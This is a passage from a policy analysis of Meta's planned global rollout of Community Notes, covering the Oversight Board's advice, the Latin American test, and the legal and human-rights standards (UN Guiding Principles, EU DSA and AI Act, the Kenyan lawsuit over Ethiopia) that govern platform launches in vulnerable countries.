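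Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report in *Two Fault Lines* that people who rate notes on X disagree along at least two lines. They fitted models with different numbers of lines and tested them on ratings the models had not seen. The typical error fell from 0.377 with no line to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, and a third line hardly helped. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

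On X, then, notes usually stay hidden when there is a second division, though some of those notes may have been less helpful. A harmful note is more likely to pass when the people it harms are a small share of the raters, as in the example. South Asian organisations gave the Oversight Board some evidence that majorities had used X's notes harmfully in India, but the Board could not tell how common this was.

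### What the Oversight Board advised

In November 2025 the Board accepted a request from Meta for advice on which countries to leave out. Meta already knew about the general problem, since it had listed possible reasons for leaving a country out, including limits on free expression and disagreement "driven more by socio-ethnic divides than political ideology". It asked the Board not to focus on the product's design or algorithm, although changing the algorithm would be the most direct way to deal with a second division. The Board raised this anyway, reporting that experts saw no technical reason why the program could not use several lines of division.

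The Board received 23 public comments and held two roundtables with about 30 researchers, fact-checkers, rights advocates and technical experts from the Americas, Africa, Asia and Europe. Eight of the comments came from the United States and Canada, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and none from sub-Saharan Africa. Two participants wrote in Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* that the Board had "cast a wide net". The consultation may be enough for general principles, but so few people could not describe what a harmful note would look like in every country. The Board itself told Meta to consult experts and affected people in the countries that might receive the product.

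Several comments discussed how long notes take to appear. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, wrote that a note on X took 14 days on average. The Board cites studies that found average delays of about 26 and 66 hours. Even a 26-hour delay is too long for a post that most people see within hours.

The Board published its opinion on 26 March 2026.

| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
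|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out at first, until Meta shows that it can protect contributors' privacy |
| High-risk election | Do not introduce notes before or during the election if safeguards are insufficient |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first, until tests show that safeguards work |
| Crisis or long conflict | Do not introduce notes |
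| Languages that Meta cannot properly support | Delay |
| Violent divisions that do not follow a single line | Use extreme caution and test in easier places first |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |

A language needs enough raters for its notes to pass. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes. A typical Greek note had 19 ratings, while the overall figure was 37. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, so recruiting more Greek raters would probably help more than changing the formula. Hindi stayed slightly below the overall rate after the same adjustment. The Board also noted that people may understand a translated "helpful" button differently, which would change what the ratings mean. Local people could test this cheaply before launch.

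### Why harm that a product creates counts for more

The Board wants Meta to give more weight to harm that Community Notes could create than to harm it might fail to prevent. The launch would help to cause harm if the police identified a contributor through the product, or if a published note stirred up hatred against a minority. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm. When a false post gets no note, the product has only failed to help. During the 2024 riots that followed a stabbing in Southport, England, for example, five prominent accounts that spread false information on X published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

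This distinction works well when a company adds notes to the protections people already have. But if Meta ends fact-checking when it introduces notes, some false posts that fact-checkers would have labelled will have neither a label nor a note. The people misled by those posts are worse off because of the launch, even though the notes did no harm. The Board recognises that the risks depend on whether fact-checking continues. Meta should therefore count the loss of fact-checking as a harm it creates, not as an inadequacy of Community Notes.

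Sparse notes can also mislead people. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research that found putting warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate.

### Meta's answer and the test in Latin America

The Board's one formal recommendation was that Meta send it the criteria for expansion every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how it had applied them to each country. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, describes the company's response as "implementing in part". Meta said it intended to tell the Board about any criteria it considered, which might include a risk matrix, and to discuss the form of the reports. It acknowledged the advice to give more weight to harms the product creates, but it set no date for the first report and did not commit to leaving out any country.

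In September 2026 Meta began a test in Mexico and all the Spanish-speaking countries of Central and South America, 16 countries in total. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, people there can sign up as contributors, but Meta will not publish notes or begin to move away from fact-checkers until it is confident that the product works well. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that the company gave no timeline.

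In their response on 10 September, the Board's co-chairs welcomed the decision to test before expanding but said that the risk factors in their opinion "certainly exist" in some of the 16 countries, and that they had not yet received the criteria (Oversight Board (2026), *Statement on Meta's Community Notes testing*). The International Fact-Checking Network said that Nicaragua had abolished elections and was detaining dissidents, El Salvador and Ecuador had well-documented disinformation networks, and Venezuela had long been unstable (reported in Engadget, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). The network's members have a financial interest in the outcome because Meta pays fact-checkers, but this does not make its description of these countries wrong.

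Whether the test goes against the Board's advice depends on whose risk is considered. Readers don't see the notes, so the notes can't mislead them, and the Board's warnings mostly concern a full launch. But contributors are already taking part, and someone in Nicaragua who writes a note contradicting the government leaves a record of it with Meta. The company told the Board that it keeps contributor records separate from user profiles, but the Board could not confirm that this was enough. The Board wanted Meta to run simulated attacks on the system and adopt a clear policy on police requests before including repressive countries, but Meta mentioned neither in its reply.

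The test also offers the same six languages as in the United States: English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. Quechua speakers in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador can take part only in another language, so the test will reveal little about how notes would work in Quechua.

### What the public can learn from the test

People outside Meta know which countries are in the test and who can sign up, but they can't see how many notes would have passed, how long this would have taken or whom those notes would have harmed. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026), who represents a European network of fact-checkers, objects that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep fact-checking. For instance, it has not named a minimum share of notes that must pass or a maximum delay.

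Results from the United States help little. Meta reports 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes there, and over 200 million people who saw a note in July 2026. Mündges contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. But the two figures measure different things. The European figure counts every labelled piece of content, including copies that software labelled automatically, while the American figure counts notes, and Meta can attach one note to several identical posts.

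Checking how many known falsehoods received a community note is more informative. Engadget cites an analysis by the publication Indicator, which found that only 3% of Instagram posts debunked by the news agency AFP's American bureau had one. Contributors may have corrected other posts that AFP didn't check, but the low share still suggests that notes would be a poor replacement for fact-checkers.

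Meta does not seem to have moved beyond the test since September. *Las notas comunitarias de Meta y los riesgos para los derechos humanos*, published on 6 November 2026 by the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, still described the project as a pilot.

### The case for waiting

Holding a product back makes most sense when a mistake would cause severe harm that is hard to reverse, and when people already have a partial substitute. Both conditions apply to Community Notes in some of the test countries. Meta can delete a false note about a minority, but it can't undo an attack that the note encouraged or free a contributor from prison. Fact-checkers already work with Meta in those countries, so a delay would not leave people without any corrections.

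A note on Facebook can harm people who never use the site if their neighbours believe it. The company's record in Myanmar shows how hard it is to catch up after a launch.

Small countries may also be easier to manipulate. The Board cites research on X's system which found that if 5–20% of raters were hostile, they could suppress helpful notes they targeted. If only 200 people regularly rated notes on politics in a small country, that would take 10 to 40 accounts, which a government or party could easily organise. Meta says it has not detected any such manipulation, but it has published notes only in the United States, where the pool of contributors is much larger.

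### The case against waiting

If a product helps people, delaying it deprives them of that help. Wojcik and colleagues found that Twitter users in the United States who saw notes selected by the scoring rule were significantly less likely to share the annotated posts than users who did not see the notes. Notes also add information without removing anyone's post, which matters in countries where platforms have wrongly deleted much lawful speech.

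The scoring rule may also reduce hostility among contributors. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares ratings before and after the rule's introduction in March 2022. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the quality of notes stayed the same. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as new contributors joining.

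Poor countries would probably wait longest. Unreliable internet access, weak civil society and unsupported languages are more common there, and the Board advises Meta to start in places similar to those where it already has data. But poor countries may also have the most to gain. The Board acknowledges that notes could provide context where there is little or no professional fact-checking, and that people under repressive governments could use them to challenge official versions of events if their identities were safe. A company that launches only in easy places will also keep improving the product for those places.

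Meta can't change some of these conditions, such as war, but it can add Quechua, protect contributors' identities and adapt the algorithm to several divisions. If poor language support is a reason to delay, a company can neglect a language and then use the poor support as an excuse to keep its speakers waiting. For problems it can fix, the company should therefore publish a plan and a date along with its decision to delay.

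Other problems appear only when people use the product. Google learned how many photos its eye-screening program would reject only after nurses in Thai clinics began using it, and Meta can't know how Peruvians will use a "helpful" button until some of them try it. A delay therefore needs to include testing and consultation. If Meta waited a year without either, it would postpone the benefits without reducing the risks much.

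### Can a staged launch reduce the risk?

A staged launch lets a company learn from real use before it exposes everyone to the product. Meta's hidden test could be the first stage. The later stages below are one possible design, not Meta's announced plan.

| Stage | Who is at risk | What Meta could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors write notes that nobody else sees | Contributors | Which notes would pass, how quickly, and in which languages |
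| A small random group of users sees notes | Also people whom the notes discuss | Whether notes change what readers believe and share |
| Everyone sees notes, and fact-checking continues | The whole country | Rare harms and attempts at manipulation |
| Fact-checking ends | The whole country, with less protection | How far notes depended on fact-checkers |

The hidden stage is a good time to look for the problem affecting minorities. In the invented example, the scam warning and the false claim had identical scores, but someone who knew the country could tell them apart by reading them. Meta could give independent local reviewers, including members of minorities, a sample of the notes that would have passed. This would not require recording any contributor's ethnicity.

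A hidden test can't fully show how people will use the product after launch, because they behave differently when notes have consequences. A disinformation network has little reason to manipulate notes that nobody will read. Contributors may also lose interest if their work never appears, making the product look less popular than it would be after launch.

Small trials can miss rare harms. Suppose one published note in 2,000 puts someone in danger. A trial with 500 notes would have a 78% chance of including no such note, but if the country later had 50,000 notes, about 25 would be dangerous. A trial that finds no harm is therefore weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare but severe. Starting in easier countries has a similar limitation, because good results where nearly everyone speaks Spanish are little evidence that the product will work well where many people speak an Indigenous language.

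A company that launches in stages also needs to be prepared to stop. Once it has announced a launch and recruited thousands of volunteers, it may be tempted to treat every result as good enough. It can limit this temptation by publishing, before each stage, the results that would make it pause or withdraw. For Community Notes, these could include notes taking longer than a set time to appear, less than a set share of known falsehoods receiving notes, and any confirmed case of a contributor being identified.

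Ending fact-checking is the hardest step to reverse. According to press reports cited by the Board, Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026 but reduced their funding. Some of these organisations might close without Meta's money, and Meta could not quickly bring them back if notes failed. Notes would also get worse, because contributors must link to a source and often cite fact-checkers. Meta could avoid much of this risk by keeping fact-checkers until notes have been public through at least one national election, and then deciding separately whether to end their work.

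## What must companies do under law and international standards?

Meta can ignore the Oversight Board's advice on Community Notes because it is not binding. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard calling for companies to consult local people, are not binding either. The EU has binding laws, but they mostly protect people in the EU, and they recommend consultation without requiring it.

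| Instrument | Whom it covers | Consultation with affected people | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | All companies | Expected, but not legally binding | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, risk assessments | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Recommended | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU AI Act, rules on data | Developers of high-risk systems for use in the EU | Not mentioned | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
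| EU AI Act, rights assessments | Public bodies and some private firms that use high-risk systems | Recommended | Set by each member state |

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They apply to every company, even where the local government does not protect people's rights. A company should find out how its activities could harm people, prevent or reduce that harm, check whether its measures work, and help remedy harm it has caused.

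Principle 18 calls for meaningful consultation with the groups that may be affected, on a scale that suits the company's size and the situation. The official commentary says companies should assess the risks before major decisions, such as entering a market or launching a product.

No court or regulator enforces the principles, and UN experts can only urge companies to follow them. Nearly a year before the war in Ethiopia, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, called on social media companies to keep in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society and set up fast channels for reporting dangerous posts. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that Facebook instead chose "soft actions" over removing hateful posts, to avoid lowering its user engagement metrics.

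The principles can still help people who sue. In the Kenyan case against Meta, Amnesty International cited them to argue that the court should not ignore abuses by companies operating in Kenya. The judge let the case proceed, but on the basis of Kenya's constitution.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms that serve people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must take regional and linguistic aspects into account. The EU also encourages platforms to involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate, but only in the law's introductory text, which creates no duties.

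A platform must also give users a reason when it removes or restricts their posts, and send an anonymous copy to a public database. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million of these records from November 2023, including many from shopping sites. Platforms cited their own terms of service in 99.8% of cases and the law in 0.2%. The DSA thus leaves platforms to decide most of what they forbid, including which local insults count as hate speech.

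The European Commission enforces the rules for the largest platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### What platforms reported about each language

Since July 2025 the largest platforms have had to use a common template for their transparency reports. They must give the number of reviewers and the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first such reports from eight platforms, which cover the second half of 2025.

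| Platform | How it divided the figures | Overall accuracy | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 95% |
| TikTok | By country | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' posts | By country | 98.9% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | Not at all | 92% | 93% |

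Only Facebook and Instagram covered every language. The study counts LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by language but elsewhere describes it as reporting by country. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts.

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its recall is only 52%, which is possible when violations are rare. The recall figures are also hard to interpret. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' posts but 99.96% for advertisements, so it may have used different definitions for the two. X's 98.7% would be impressive if X had searched a random sample of posts for missed violations, but much less so if X counted only posts that its system had already flagged.

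The moderator counts have similar problems. Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators with no assigned language and did not explain what they did. X reported more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

### What outsiders still cannot check

The public database contains only posts that platforms acted on, so it has no record of hateful posts that stay online. Researchers also can't use it to identify wrongful removals, because its entries describe each decision without including the post.

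Even the number of decisions is uncertain. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' posts for breaking its terms, but the database contains only about 170,000. X reported almost 21 million, and the database has none. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which source was more accurate or why they differed.

Country-wide figures, like company-wide averages, can hide poor results in a minority language. The required figures also leave out languages that are not official EU languages, such as Arabic and Turkish, though millions of people in the EU speak them.

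The European Commission can demand a platform's internal data. Approved researchers can apply for such data to study risks in the EU, but Trujillo and colleagues cite work that found substantial barriers to access. The DSA gives no equivalent right to someone studying hate speech in Amharic in Ethiopia.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and some medical devices. Hate-speech classifiers are not on the list. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that reflect the place and circumstances in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. For an eye-screening program, this could mean including photos taken in badly lit clinics. The rule would not have covered Google's trial in Thailand, because it applies to systems that are sold or used in the EU or whose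 results are used there.

Some organisations must also assess how these systems could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must identify which groups the system is likely to affect in their setting, what harm it could do and how people can complain. A welfare office would therefore have to consider minorities among its own applicants, even if the developer had tested only for differences between men and women. The Act suggests involving representatives of those groups, but an office can complete the assessment without speaking to them.

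Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under that proposal, a bank might not have to assess its credit-scoring system until the end of 2027.

### The Kenyan lawsuit over Ethiopia

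Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. His father was killed after Facebook users accused him of supporting Tigrayan forces. Another claimant, Fisseha Tekle, is an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International. He also faced false accusations on Facebook and says it is not safe to return to Ethiopia. The third claimant is the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the country's constitution.

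Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the text of the court's first major ruling, sets out the claims. The claimants say that Facebook failed to remove posts inciting violence and that its software recommended such posts to users in Kenya. They also say that Meta unlawfully discriminated against users in Africa by treating users in other countries better. This claim could make unequal spending on safety a constitutional question.

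The claimants want Meta to stop hateful posts from spreading and to hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. They also want two funds for victims, one for harm from ordinary posts and one for harm from sponsored posts. *Kenya court rules it can hear case against Meta* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) puts the total at £1.8 billion. The requests concern staffing and software more than consultation, which makes sense because Facebook had already received warnings about Ethiopia.

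Meta asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, for several reasons:

- It is an American company with no employees or infrastructure in Kenya. A contractor had moderated posts there but stopped in March 2023.
- The events took place in Ethiopia, and Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad.
- Facebook's users agree to its terms of service, which send disputes to courts in California.
- A Kenyan court could not put into effect the changes that the claimants want to Facebook's software and moderation.

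On 3 April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's request. The judge found that the case went beyond a contract dispute and concerned the actions of moderators based in Kenya, which could affect people's rights in other countries. The two sides disagreed about how far Meta was present in Kenya, and the judge thought a trial should settle this.

The judge sent the case to Kenya's chief justice, who was to appoint at least three judges to hear it, without deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. One question for them is whether there is "intentional algorithmic bias" against particular regions. If the claimants have to prove intent, evidence that Meta spent less on safety in Africa may not be enough. According to allAfrica's *Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy*, the claimants also rely on tests by the campaign group Global Witness and others of how well Facebook detected hate speech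 in Amharic. Such tests could show that the system failed, but not Meta's reasons for allowing the failure.

Meta then took the question of jurisdiction to Kenya's Court of Appeal, according to *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* by Foxglove, a British group that supports the claimants. The latest step was a High Court hearing scheduled for 12 November 2026, where Meta was to oppose the claimants' request to add new evidence. By then the case was almost four years old and had not reached trial.

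### Why jurisdiction decides who has a remedy

Jurisdiction is a court's authority to hear a case. Without it, a judge can't examine the evidence or award compensation, even if the claim is strong. If Meta's argument succeeded, people in most countries would have to sue in the United States, where they might not know anyone or be able to afford a lawyer.

People harmed abroad might lose in American courts even with a good lawyer. Two Rohingya women sued Meta there, alleging that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages in Myanmar. An appeals court ruled against them under Section 230, a law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what users post. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that the women asked for a rehearing, which Meta opposes.

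The Kenyan ruling may be hard to use elsewhere because it depends partly on the moderators who worked in Nairobi. Few countries have had a moderation centre, and Meta no longer uses the one in Kenya. If using local moderators exposes a company to lawsuits, it can reduce that risk by having posts reviewed abroad or by AI. This incentive would discourage local hiring that could prevent harm.

Companies would find it much harder to escape a test based on where they offer products and earn revenue than one based on where their moderators work. Nothias describes a separate case in which Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta over working conditions. His lawyers argued that Meta offered its products in Kenya and earned advertising revenue there, and this helped persuade a labour court in 2023 to keep Meta in the case.

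Winning on jurisdiction does not guarantee a quick result. Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in Motaung's case and a related one in September 2024. A judge was due to rule on both cases in February 2026 but postponed the decision, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*. Governments may also have reasons to protect companies. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

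Local courts can provide a remedy, though. In September 2026, a judge in Lagos ordered Meta to pay $100,000 in a case about profiling Nigerian users for advertising, and gave it eight weeks to comply (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The payment is tiny for Meta, but an order to change how it uses Nigerians' data could matter more.

### Countries with weak institutions

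In March 2025, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors human rights in African Union countries, adopted a resolution on technology companies and fact-checking. The Commission also began work on guidelines to help governments monitor whether companies protect the accuracy of information. Just Security quotes the Commission's concern that community notes could be "captured by forces that do not respect human rights". The resolution puts political pressure on companies but creates no legal duty for them.

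The UN's independent scientific panel on AI presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. According to Orembo, the panel found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries because they have structural weaknesses and little AI infrastructure, and depend heavily on foreign technology. The panel also warned that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources, citing translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides.

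Orembo argues that a transparency report is useful only if somebody can act on it. In the EU, a journalist who found that a platform had no reviewers for Greek could publish the story, and the European Commission could investigate. In a country with a frightened press and no independent regulator, the same information might change nothing. Copying the DSA's reporting rules would therefore help less there, though the figures could still be valuable to researchers and courts abroad if companies had to publish them.

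### Could local laws become tools of censorship?

Some countries outside Europe have begun to require companies to have a local presence or assess risks. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. Under the Act, companies should also try to assess how high-impact systems affect people's basic rights, but this assessment is not compulsory.

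In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that platforms operating in the country must have an office and a representative there. This makes it easier for Brazilians to sue, but it also gives the authorities more control over what platforms publish. Brazil had blocked X for more than a month in 2024, after the company closed its local office and defied court orders to block certain accounts. X returned only after it appointed a representative, paid fines and blocked the accounts. People could see this as accountability or censorship, depending on whether they thought the accounts were dangerous.

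Other governments have gone further. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, because they had not registered with the government. It lifted the ban within days, after police killed protesters. In February 2026 India cut the time that platforms have to obey official removal orders from 36 hours to three, which leaves them little time to ask a local expert whether a post is harmful. Since 2020, Ethiopia has required platforms to remove hate speech and disinformation within 24 hours of being notified. The government was a party to the war in Tigray, so it had a stake in what counted as disinformation during the war.

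Governments can still regulate platforms without choosing which posts to remove. A law can require a company to consult affected groups before launch, employ enough reviewers for each major language and publish its error rates. Publishing figures such as the recall of an Amharic classifier does not restrict anyone's speech. Consultation rules are riskier if officials decide who represents the public, so independent organisations and minorities need a right to take part without government approval.

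A government's power to order removals needs stronger limits, such as requiring an order from an independent court, allowing appeals and publishing every request. Penalties should fall on the company, not its local staff, because an employee who faces prison will probably remove whatever the government asks. These limits may fail where courts are not independent, so a narrower law on staffing and error rates is safer there.

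Small countries also have less bargaining power than Brazil or India, since a platform can leave a small market without losing much revenue. Orembo suggests that African countries pool their experts in an African Union safety institute that could test foreign systems in African languages. If these countries also agreed on common rules for launching a product, a company that refused to follow them would risk losing access to many countries at once.
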